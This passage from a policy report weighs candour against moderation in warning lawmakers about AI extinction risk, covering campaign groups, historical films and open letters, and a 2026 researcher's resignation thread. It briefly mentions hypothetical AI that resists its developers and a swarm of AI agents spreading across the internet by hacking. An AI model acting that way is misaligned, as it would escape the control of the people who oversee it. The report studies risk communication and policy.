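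### Whether leaving something out is lying

The most common objection to Leahy and Alfour was that omission is not lying. One commenter took iron supplements once a week and never mentioned it, so people presumably assumed he didn't. Nobody would call him a liar, because people don't expect to hear about such things.

His example suggests that silence misleads listeners more when they expect the speaker to raise the matter. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that her adviser is worried about extinction. If she expects 90% of worried advisers to mention it, and this one doesn't, she should lower her estimate to about 9% (0.05/0.55). If she expects only 20% to mention it, she should lower her estimate only to about 44% (0.4/0.9). If the adviser is worried, the silence has misled her badly in the first case and hardly at all in the second. Leahy and Alfour's argument therefore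 holds only if officials expect AI experts to volunteer their worst fears. Most officials probably do, since warning them about dangers is a large part of an expert's job.

Silence is much harder to defend once someone asks directly. At a US Senate hearing, Senator Gary Peters asked about the risk from AGI and catastrophic predictions. Jason Matheny, who then headed the RAND Corporation, a research institute, began his answer with "I don't know" and then recommended policies that would make sense in any case. Commenters on Leahy and Alfour's post argued over whether this was evasion. One thought the senator was asking about timing, while another noted that two other witnesses had just played down apocalyptic risks and Matheny had not contradicted them. None of the commenters knew what Matheny believed, but one suggested he could have been brief, uncertain and candid by saying that forecasting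 is very difficult but the catastrophic concerns seemed credible to him.

In *On Lies and Liars*, Alfour replied to the objection and conceded that the original post had lacked nuance. He defined a lie as "anti-information", meaning communication that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. This includes omission and misdirection as well as false statements. He allowed exceptions, such as lying to a murderer who asks where a friend is hiding, bluffing in a game or protecting one's private life. He also accepted that people can lie by accident, and that an honest person can lie consistently by repeating the convenient arguments of a dishonest group.

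This definition is close to this report's definition of factual accuracy, which includes the impression a claim leaves. It is a good standard for judging messages but a poor basis for accusing people, because it covers many who meant no harm. In the original post, Leahy and Alfour accused tactical advocates of "lying for personal gain". Commenters reasonably objected that someone who seeks influence to protect everyone is not acting for personal gain in the ordinary sense. Alfour replied that influence benefits the person who gains it, whatever she plans to do with it, but a person can benefit from influence without seeking it for that reason.

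Campaigners who speak bluntly can also fail Alfour's test. In October 2023 ControlAI, a campaign group whose director also worked at Conjecture, hired a truck to drive around Parliament Square in London. The truck showed a video of Christiano giving a 50% overall chance of doom, and had a slogan on its back against responsible scaling, which Christiano had supported. One commenter thought the quotations were accurate but worried that passers-by would assume the people in the video shared the campaign's other opinions.

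### The case for candour and the case for moderation

When MIRI began to focus on communications, several people advised its staff to be more diplomatic, stay well inside the Overton window and build credibility instead of risking it on strange-sounding claims. MIRI declined, accepting that some people might ignore it or stop inviting it for a while. It argued that plenty of other organisations were already taking the moderate approach, even though many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI. It also thought audiences were numb to ordinary politics and knew when someone was manipulating them. Above all, it believed that only "the full unvarnished message" could persuade governments to do something as drastic as halting frontier AI.

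If MIRI is right that moderate groups already do their part, that is a reason for one more organisation to be candid, but not for all of them to be. The claim about audiences is doubtful. *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)* reports that MIRI's team struggles to write precisely for people who won't work through dense passages, and fears that readers will suspect a sales pitch when the writing is engaging. If readers can make that mistake, they can presumably also take marketing for candour.

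MIRI's last argument depends on its belief that nothing less than a halt would work. Suppose a mild law has a 40% chance of passing and would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, while a strict law has a 3% chance and would reduce it by 15 points. The expected reduction is 0.8 points for the mild law and 0.45 for the strict one. But if the mild law would reduce the risk by only half a point, its expected reduction is 0.2 points, and the strict law is the better one to pursue. MIRI thinks compromises would achieve almost nothing, so it gives up little by being candid, while an advocate who expects more from partial measures would give up more.

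A candid speaker can also be wrong. MIRI says it is "simply telling the truth as we know it", but it states as fact that building misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, and the evidence doesn't support that much certainty. A commenter on the LessWrong post *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (2024) attacked the forecasting record of Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, saying that he had expected a small group to build AGI by writing a program that improved itself, and had mocked the neural networks behind today's systems. Yudkowsky's unsoftened opinion shows listeners what he thinks, but to judge how likely disaster is, they also need to know how many well-informed people disagree with him, and why.

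Eli Tyre, who had interviewed people in AI policy, gave a sympathetic account of the moderates in reply to Leahy and Alfour. He believed many of them promoted rules for frontier AI by warning that it could help people make bioweapons, although they worried more about AI taking over. He did not think they were lying, because they considered bioweapons a real danger. Officials are overloaded and judge proposals quickly, often by who supports them. If inexperienced campaigners present an idea badly, staffers may reject it when a better-prepared group brings it six months later. Tyre thought this effect was real, but his only evidence that speaking frankly about superintelligence damages people's credibility was one second-hand anecdote.

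Fear alone may not persuade a legislator for long. The POLITICO article *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* describes how Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, said he was "freaked out" by frontier models and called for regulation. A year later he co-chaired the House AI Task Force and was no longer convinced that Congress had to act. Before legislating, he said, "I would need to know what is the threat or the harm". His remark supports explaining a danger in detail more than it supports toning it down. An advocate who fears loss of control could answer him by describing how it might happen, but the description would need to be longer than a slogan.

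### When bioweapons stand in for extinction

Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, objects to people using the bioweapons argument when their main fear is superintelligence. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he recalls urging the other guests at a dinner with an elected official to speak their minds. The boldest concern anyone raised was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that his own worries were much bigger, and that superintelligence wiping out humanity could begin in as little as three years.

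Soares thinks such substitutions waste a meeting, confuse people who are trying to understand the problem and look suspicious. They also reduce an advocate's credibility, because someone who spent last year warning about bioweapons will sound odd when she returns to say that everyone may die. The resulting law may also address the wrong danger. A rule that makes companies check who orders synthetic DNA would hinder terrorists but do little about an AI that resists its developers. Substitution does less harm when one measure would address both dangers, as independent testing of frontier models might.

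A volunteer who spent about a year at the campaign group PauseAI at first expected people who joined for other reasons to start worrying about extinction later, as people who become vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. He persuaded the organisers of "Artists Against Generative AI", a Facebook group with 80,000 members, to share PauseAI's material, but nobody responded. Media campaigns about copyright also drew little attention. He now thinks PauseAI should put the threat of extinction at the front of everything it does. His experience is consistent with the survey in which messages about jobs beat messages about extinction, because people can find a message compelling without joining a group that has other priorities.

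SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, shows how difficult it is to learn from a single case. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. A friend of his who helped write it concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a weaker one might have passed. Soares noted that prominent Republicans described regulation as a threat to innovation and to the race with China, and concluded that they had never heard the real reason for it. He admitted that he and his friend had both interpreted the evidence to fit what they already believed, and recalled expecting that his version would probably be less likely to pass but would improve the debate. A critic argued that attitudes in Washington had changed almost entirely because AI had become more capable. If so, choosing between candour and moderation matters less than either side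 believes.

Soares offers the reception of his and Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as better evidence. They approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised the book strongly, one gave qualified support and one had no time. The title is about as blunt as a warning can be, so these responses count against the idea that serious people always recoil from such language. But most elected officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book privately would yet do so in public. Tyre's moderates would predict this if open agreement is still politically risky.

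### Plain warnings to British lawmakers

ControlAI has the fullest record of giving politicians an unsoftened warning. García Martínez (2025), a policy adviser to the group, briefed members of the UK's parliaments between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, as she describes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Just over a third were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. She had doubled the number of meetings by the time she wrote the sequel, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Andrea Miotti (2026) writes in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* that the group had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries by March 2026, "without mincing words". He credits its work with two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament.

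These are the group's own accounts of its success. An evaluation posted on the EA Forum, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, found that 125 parliamentarians had signed the campaign's statement by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. The signatories included roughly 46 MPs, or 7% of the House of Commons. The campaign gained at most 78 signatures for every 100 meetings, a high rate for a small organisation that relied mostly on cold approaches. But lawmakers who agree to a meeting about AI are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the email.

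The lawmakers signed ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which is milder than the briefings. In it, they declare that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. A lawmaker could agree with that without thinking that extinction is likely or that development should stop. The campaign therefore shows that frank talk about extinction need not prevent cooperation, but not that lawmakers accept the policy ControlAI wants most.

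ControlAI has since asked for more. According to the same evaluation, eleven MPs from three parties, including some of its signatories, sponsored an amendment to create emergency powers over AI, though the Commons had not yet considered it. Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence. It is a private member's bill, and these very rarely become law. In July 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reported growing support in London for doing so. These developments show policy attention, but none has yet changed a rule.

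The evaluation compares ControlAI's sign-ups with those of other British campaigns that sought endorsements from individual parliamentarians. Such comparisons can show whether 125 is a large number but not whether candour produced it, because the campaigns also differ in their subjects, requests and staff persistence. ControlAI's UK supporters have also sent more than 10,000 emails, so some lawmakers may have signed because their constituents wrote to them.

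No comparable group of lawmakers heard a softened version of the same briefing. ControlAI could create one by choosing at random which lawmakers hear about extinction and which hear only about nearer dangers, and then asking all of them to sign the same statement. With 80 lawmakers in each group, the experiment would have a good chance of detecting a difference of about 20 percentage points in the share who signed. But ControlAI believes in telling lawmakers everything, and it would have to withhold its main concern from half of them, at least until they had decided whether to sign.

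## Films, open letters and short statements that reached governments, 1983 to 2023

Campaign groups such as ControlAI have to persuade lawmakers one meeting at a time, but a film or an open letter can reach a head of government within days. Commentators have credited several such films and letters with changing policy on computers or AI. Whether those commentators are right depends partly on how issues normally get onto a government's agenda.

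The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of when governments act in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after interviewing people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He described three largely independent processes. Officials come to see something as a problem. Specialists work out proposals, often years before anyone asks for them. Political will rises and falls with elections and the public mood. A government is likely to act when all three come together, a moment Kingdon called a "policy window". The window soon closes, so a proposal that is already written has a great advantage.

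The same film can matter a great deal in one case and hardly at all in another. As a made-up example, suppose that in a given year there is a 20% chance that leaders notice a problem, a 50% chance that a workable proposal is ready and a 10% chance that the politics are favourable. If action requires all three and they are independent, the chance of action is 1%. A film that triples the chance that leaders notice raises the chance of action to 3%. If a workable proposal and favourable politics are each 90% likely, the same film raises it from 16% to 49%.

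Kingdon also distinguished the agenda (the subjects that officials take seriously) from the alternatives (the proposals they choose between). He found that presidents and other prominent politicians mostly influence the agenda, while civil servants, legislative staff and academics mostly shape the alternatives. If he was right, an inaccurate film could put AI on the agenda without distorting the rules, as long as better-informed people write them.

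In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs explained why public attention fades. A problem exists for years while only experts worry about it. Then some event alarms the public, and people are enthusiastic about solving the problem until they realise how much the solution would cost and who would have to pay. Interest declines, and attention moves to another problem. But Downs thought organisations founded during the enthusiastic phase often survive it and go on having some effect.

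### WarGames and the directive on computer security

In the film *WarGames*, a teenager looking for computer games dials into a computer at NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks on North America, and nearly starts a nuclear war. The journalist Fred Kaplan (2016), in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, used interviews and documents from the Reagan Library to reconstruct the government's response. President Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. The next Wednesday he described the plot to his national security advisers and 16 members of Congress, some of whom suppressed smiles. He then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether anyone could really break into the military's most sensitive computers. Vessey returned a week later and told him that "the problem is much worse than you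 think". On 17 September 1984, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security of government computers and communications.

The film was accurate on the point Reagan had asked about. Its screenwriters had consulted Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND who had helped design software for the real NORAD computer. He told them that the system was supposed to be closed, but some officers left a port open so they could work from home at weekends. The film got some details wrong. Purdue cyberTAP's *War Games and Grim Warnings* explains that the hero probably could not have opened an electronic door by replaying its keypad tones, though automatically dialling numbers to find a computer does work.

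The film was much less accurate about nuclear war. NORAD's computers did produce false alarms, and the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) traces several from 1979 and 1980 to computer tests and worn-out chips. But in the film the military has handed control of its missiles to a computer, whereas President Carter's defence secretary assured him that "human safeguards" would keep false warnings from getting out of control. Reagan's question was about break-ins, so this inaccuracy did not affect the answer.

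Vessey could reply within a week because specialists had worried about the problem for years. His staff passed the question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had worked at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Latham knew that the NSA had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese systems. Kaplan told MIT Technology Review (2016) that, according to a senior intelligence official, colleagues came to realise that other countries could do the same to the United States. Kaplan said everyone he later asked confirmed this.

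Kaplan writes that Ware's warnings, which began in 1967, "went unheeded for decades". *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1999), an internal NSA history later declassified, suggests that this is an exaggeration. In 1972 the Defense Intelligence Agency asked for a security check of its databases, and a tester at a distant terminal took control of the whole system. The NSA set up a small information centre on computer security the following year, though officials turned down a request for 67 posts to work on it. The Pentagon formally created its Computer Security Center on 1 January 1981, more than two years before the film opened. In Kingdon's terms, specialists had identified the problem and an organisation was ready to deal with it, but few people in power were interested.

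Documents from the time support only part of the story about the film. A CIA note of 7 September 1983 is filed with a draft of the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983). It records that Kenneth deGraffenreid of the National Security Council staff had convened a working group to rewrite President Carter's 1977 policy on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, less than three months after Reagan's question, and its draft extended the policy to computers. That timing fits Kaplan's account, but the note does not mention the film. Neither does Johnson, who attributes the directive to fears about Soviet interception and vulnerable computers, and to pressure from deGraffenreid and his colleagues. Johnson also lists the exposure of the Walker spy ring as a cause, but the FBI arrested John Walker in May 1985, eight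 months after Reagan signed the directive, so his list is not entirely reliable either.

Changes to the draft over the winter suggest that the president's interest did not settle its content. According to notes from the CIA (1983), the agency's deputy director persuaded the drafters to take computers out, but by early February 1984 the NSA had produced another version that restored everything the CIA had opposed. The disagreement was mainly about power. The CIA warned in its *Comparison of Proposed NSDD with PD-24* that agencies would lose the right to buy their own computers and word processors, and it asked whether it was proper for a military agency to protect private citizens' information. If Reagan had demanded a policy on computers because of the film, it is hard to see why officials felt free to take computers out.

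The final text, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), justifies including computers by arguing that new technology was erasing the distinction between computers and telecommunications, a reason unrelated to the film. A revision of the 1977 policy would probably have had to address that eventually. The film therefore most likely brought the revision forward and made computers harder to leave out.

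Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched the film with Reagan, denies that films influenced the president's policy on the Soviet Union or nuclear weapons. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan*, he says Reagan had formed those opinions well before. His denial is compatible with Kaplan's account, which is about computer security. Reagan may have had no firm opinion on that subject, and a vivid story probably influences a leader more when he has not yet made up his mind.

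The film also reached Congress, where its influence may have been greater. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that committees considering the first federal laws against hacking in 1984 watched clips from it, and that someone described it as a realistic picture of the threat. Those provisions led to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, still the main US law on hacking. *Is this a game, or is it real?* cites the historian Stephanie Schulte's finding that every major American news organisation also asked officials whether the plot could happen, so officials would have faced Reagan's question even if he had not seen the film.

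The directive lasted three years in its original form. It put the NSA, a secretive agency barred from spying on Americans, in charge of securing computers far outside the military. Representative Jack Brooks of Texas objected, and Congress reversed the decision with the Computer Security Act of 1987, which gave responsibility for most civilian systems to the National Bureau of Standards. Reagan had asked a good question and received a correct answer, but the answer did not settle who should run computer security, and the officials who had a proposal ready gave that job to the NSA.

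### Slaughterbots and the talks on autonomous weapons

Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, released the short film *Slaughterbots* in November 2017. In it, militaries develop palm-sized drones that find a person by themselves, fly up to the head and set off a small explosive charge. Terrorists obtain the drones and carry out mass killings. Russell says at the end that the film is more than speculation, because it shows the result of combining and miniaturising existing technologies. Campaigners showed it to diplomats in Geneva that month, during a UN meeting on autonomous weapons.

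Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, called the film "very much science fiction" in an article summarised by CNAS (2017). He did not dispute that someone could build such a drone, but he thought the film's other assumptions ranged from doubtful to fanciful. It assumed that governments would mass-produce the drones as weapons of mass destruction and fail to keep them from terrorists, that the terrorists could carry out large coordinated attacks, and that nobody would have an effective defence.

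Russell and three colleagues answered Scharre point by point. They argued that mass production of such weapons was a realistic prospect and that a treaty could prevent it, which would make it much harder for terrorists to get large numbers of them. In a further reply, carried by CNAS (2018), Scharre said that people who "agree on what is technologically feasible" could still disagree strongly about what would happen, because they had different views of politics and institutions. He also admitted in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (Scharre, 2018) that recent events weakened his position on one point, since several non-state groups had launched mass drone attacks in the previous few weeks.

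The dispute shows how hard it can be to judge the accuracy of a film about the future. An engineer can check whether a drone can carry an explosive and recognise a face, but nobody could check in 2017 whether governments would lose control of such drones ten years later. The film's makers could defend each component as real, but viewers may have concluded that the whole sequence was likely, which the evidence did not show.

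Officials had taken up autonomous weapons well before the film. Between 2009 and 2012, Scharre led the working group behind the US Defense Department's policy on them. By July 2015, according to CNAS (2015), governments at the UN were already arguing about what counted as an autonomous weapon. Some thought existing systems qualified, while Britain said that such weapons "do not and may never" exist. The film could make diplomats more worried about one kind of weapon, but it could not resolve the disagreement over definitions. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), these weapons are defined by their ability to select and attack targets without human intervention, and not all of them rely on AI.

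The talks have progressed slowly since then. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that already restricts mines and blinding lasers. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to spend two more years developing an "instrument". Governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The UN's disarmament chief called the result a significant achievement and said a treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

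Lack of attention does not explain the delay. In October 2026, 163 states supported a UN resolution that called for negotiations, and experts had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules before the conference began. But according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan for binding rules that about 100 countries supported. The convention has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so each of them has a veto, which a more realistic film would not have removed. Even if each member were 99% likely to accept a treaty, and they decided independently, the chance that all of them would accept it would be only about 28%.

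One idea from the film has since gained official support. Before the 2026 conference, the UN human rights office warned that autonomous weapons that target people could become increasingly available to armed groups and criminals unless governments prohibited them. This warning resembles Russell's argument and the part of the film that Scharre found least convincing. The office may have reached this view independently of the film, since drones had spread to many conflicts in the meantime.

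### President Biden and Mission: Impossible

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. That day Fortune (2023) reported that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The villain is a sentient AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, who watched it with him, said that if Biden had not already been worried about AI, the film gave him "plenty more to worry about".

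Reed did not say that the film caused the order, and the first half of the remark leaves open that Biden was already worried. Two days later, another article in Fortune (2023) went further, saying that the Entity had "helped inspire" Biden to sign. The A.V. Club's headline, *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission*, went further still, although the article quoted the same conditional sentence from Reed.

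The dates don't support the stronger versions. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order* reports that Reed was already in charge of the administration's AI strategy in spring 2023, when he invited three experts to the White House, including the former Google design ethicist Tristan Harris. The film did not open in American cinemas until July. Later that month, the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies, which it must have been negotiating for some time. According to Fortune, Biden's science advisers and his Cabinet each discussed AI at two meetings in the months before the order was drafted, and he questioned executives and civil society groups.

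The order also does not read like a response to the Entity. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024) lists privacy, civil rights, the protection of workers and consumers, competition and innovation among the order's aims, along with safety and security. The order's best-known requirement was that developers of the most powerful models report their safety test results to the government. Those reports would be useful both if a model showed signs of escaping control and if it could help someone make a biological weapon.

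Biden would almost certainly have signed some order on AI without the film. At most, the film may have made him more patient with the details. His final review of the text took 70 minutes instead of the planned 30, on a day when he also had to deal with a mass shooting in Maine and the war between Israel and Hamas. But Reed also attributed Biden's alarm to what Biden had learned about the technology, and nobody could separate the two influences. Donald Trump revoked the order less than 15 months later, on his first day back in office in January 2025.

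### The letter, the statement and the Bletchley summit

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

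The letter claimed that developers could not understand, predict or reliably control the systems they were building. It was right that people understood little about the inner workings of large language models, though developers could control much of the models' everyday behaviour. The term "digital minds" was more contentious. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, whose research the letter cited, objected that such language exaggerated what the systems were and drew attention away from how companies treated workers and used other people's data.

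No major laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Musk founded an AI company that year. In Kingdon's terms, the letter offered a simple policy with hardly any political support. A six-month pause also left hard questions open, such as how a government would verify it and what would have to change before training could resume.

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence, 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

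The sentence contains almost nothing anyone could check. It gives no probability or date, so people who put the risk at 1% could sign it alongside people who put it at 50%. By this report's definition, it is a fair simplification if readers understand only that many experts take the danger seriously, but it misleads anyone who concludes that those experts think extinction is likely. Leaving out policy also made it easier to sign. A company head who would never have accepted a pause could agree that the risk deserved attention, and governments could respond as they liked.

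Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said within a day or so that the government was looking at the statement "very carefully". On 7 June he announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. The statement probably strengthened a plan that was already forming, since eight days is very little time to conceive an international summit. The government had announced a taskforce on AI models in March, before the pause letter. On 24 May, six days before the statement, Sunak had met the heads of the same three companies, and the official account of their discussion mentioned existential threats. He also had a political motive, since he wanted to make Britain the home of global AI safety regulation.

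The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration with the European Union. In it, diplomats turned the 22-word warning into a broader and milder statement. The declaration recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but it also covered bias, privacy and human rights, and did not mention extinction. It created no binding rules. The summit's main practical results were an agreement between some governments and companies to cooperate on testing new models, a scientific report on AI risks led by Bengio, and plans for further summits.

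These commitments have had mixed success. Bengio's report, the International Scientific Report discussed earlier, appeared in full in January 2025. Britain turned its taskforce into an AI Safety Institute, which has tested models from the leading companies, but the companies took part voluntarily. The summits soon lost their focus on safety. The AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 dealt largely with investment and economic opportunity, and Britain and the United States refused to sign its declaration. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute that month. When ControlAI's supporters in Parliament signed their statement, they were still asking the government to keep its promise of binding rules.

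Most of this fits the pattern Downs described. Alarm in the spring of 2023 led to enthusiasm in the autumn, and interest faded as politicians began to think about what regulation might cost. The institute and the scientific report outlasted the enthusiasm, as he predicted for organisations founded at such a time. Without the letter and the statement, the success of ChatGPT would probably still have led to government testing of AI models in Britain. A summit on the dangers of frontier models seems less likely, because its theme was so close to the statement's.

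### Who supplied the content

A film or a single sentence sometimes got a leader's attention when years of expert warnings had not, which is a point in favour of simple messages. *WarGames* is the best example, since Ware had warned about insecure computers for 16 years before Reagan asked his question. But in all four cases officials or diplomats were already working on the subject, and they largely decided what happened next. The evidence therefore supports Kingdon's claim that prominent people set the agenda while specialists shape the proposals much better than it supports the idea that a film can determine the content of a policy.

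Accuracy made the clearest difference when someone in power checked the claim. If Latham had found that the military's computers were secure, Vessey would have told Reagan so, and the matter might well have ended there. An advocate who exaggerates relies on the official not to ask an adviser, or on the adviser not to know the answer. Nobody could have given Biden or the diplomats in Geneva such a definite answer about the future of AI, so a check would have exposed an exaggeration less easily.

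An accurate warning can still lead to a policy that does not suit the problem. The proposal that was ready in 1983 gave new powers to the agency that had helped draft it. The 2023 statement came with no proposal, so governments and companies chose measures they could accept, most of them voluntary. Advocates who expect only brief attention therefore have good reason to prepare a detailed proposal beforehand, even if their public message is short.

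These four cases also make films and letters look more influential than they are, because people remember them for the decisions that followed. To estimate how often a film about dangerous computers changes policy, a researcher would also have to count the ones that presidents watched without changing policy, and nobody keeps a list of those. The White House could supply part of that list, since Reagan and his staff watched films at Camp David on most Friday and Saturday nights they spent there.

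## The resignation thread of September 2026 and what Congress did

On 8 September 2026 a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns its basic abilities. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Reporters covered the response in Congress almost daily, so we can trace this claim forward from the day it appeared, rather than backward from a decision to the film or letter behind it.

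### Who saw the thread and who responded

The thread had nearly 76 million views within hours, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), reports 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times the figure for Jan Leike's earlier resignation from OpenAI. X can count the same person more than once, so fewer than 169 million people saw it.

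Several of Coxon's former colleagues publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct, and Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, made a similar statement. Mint reported that within two days Joe Benton of Anthropic and Josh Engels of Google had also announced their resignations.

Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reported that by 11 September dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. Reuters, in a report carried by CNA, said the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings from AI company staff and included lawmakers who seldom take a strong part in AI debates. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican from Florida, asked for a special session of the House. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said on the television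 programme The View that he had read the whole thread and found it "highly concerning".

Many of them used the thread to promote measures they already supported. Ted Lieu, the Democrat who had once told POLITICO he needed to know what the threat was before legislating, now had a bill requiring developers to build a "kill switch" into their systems. He called the thread "exhibit number 739" in its favour. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce legislation to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee on AI, which Lieu had also suggested privately to his party's leaders.

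On NBC's Meet the Press on 13 September, Coxon said a kill-switch law would soon be obsolete because a swarm of AI agents might spread across the internet by hacking. He wanted Congress to let the companies regulate themselves while it worked out a longer-term framework. The lawmakers shared his alarm but already had their own proposals, much as Kingdon's account of agendas would predict.

The top Democrat on a House or Senate committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their credibility. This is better evidence than Eli Tyre's second-hand anecdote, though it is still one person's opinion. Although Coxon had lost credibility with this lawmaker, the lawmaker still supported the select committee because it would save their own staff from having to learn extensively about AI.

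### Whether the claim was accurate

Coxon's sentence is about what developers believe, so it could be true even if AI posed no danger. Like the 22-word statement of 2023, it also leaves open how likely they think extinction is.

The developers who supported Coxon gave different time spans. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10% "within the next decade", which means by 2036, whereas Coxon's decade ends around 2030. Spread evenly over ten years, a 10% risk would be about 4% by the end of 2030. Hubinger might put the 2030 figure lower, because he considers current models relatively safe and worries about superintelligent systems that don't exist yet. Marks was closer to Coxon's date, writing that developers believe AI could cause human extinction and that it could happen "in the next few years", but he gave no probability. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI,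 put the risk at 70% unless there is stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*.

Some retellings lost these differences. A summary by paddo changed Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "this decade", which removes about six years. Solender's article instead lengthened the timeline, describing the insiders' warnings as being about a danger over the next decade. The International Business Times headline attributed to a researcher the warning that AI could cause extinction by 2030, but omitted that he was describing what developers believe.

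The phrase "the people building AI" is the weakest part of the claim, because it suggests that most or all of them agree. But Coxon wrote in his own thread that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and Marks said that concern tends to increase with seniority. Most of the named supporters worked at Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI and made safety central to the company's public identity.

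Surveys of AI researchers give Coxon partial support. In late 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, put the chance of an outcome that bad at 10% or more. The belief that AI "could" kill everyone is therefore common in the field. But the survey did not ask about a date as early as 2030, and it covered published researchers in general, not the staff of the leading companies. A confidential survey of those companies' employees would test Coxon's claim properly. On current evidence, the claim is true of a number of senior people but probably exaggerated if it means everyone.

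His accusation that the companies were behaving irresponsibly needs a similar qualification. He told Axios, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He worried about the corners people cut under pressure to race. Coxon considers the race itself irresponsible, but many readers of the thread must have imagined something more specific.

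Some people suspect that talk of extinction is advertising. If the speakers don't mean what they say, then claims that they believe it are false. Coxon anticipated this suspicion, writing "This is not a marketing stunt". He quit Anthropic after four months, and employees there have to stay for six before they own any of their stock, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of the company. He still held equity in OpenAI, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, but he called for a temporary ban on improving OpenAI's models, which would be an unlikely way to raise the value of his shares.

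The science writer Philip Ball, writing in Prospect, was dismayed at how little journalists had asked about where the claims came from. They assumed that the people who make a technology must know best. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", the presenter's only response was "Wow. Oh my god." Ball thinks the industry has spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand, and now seems to believe it.

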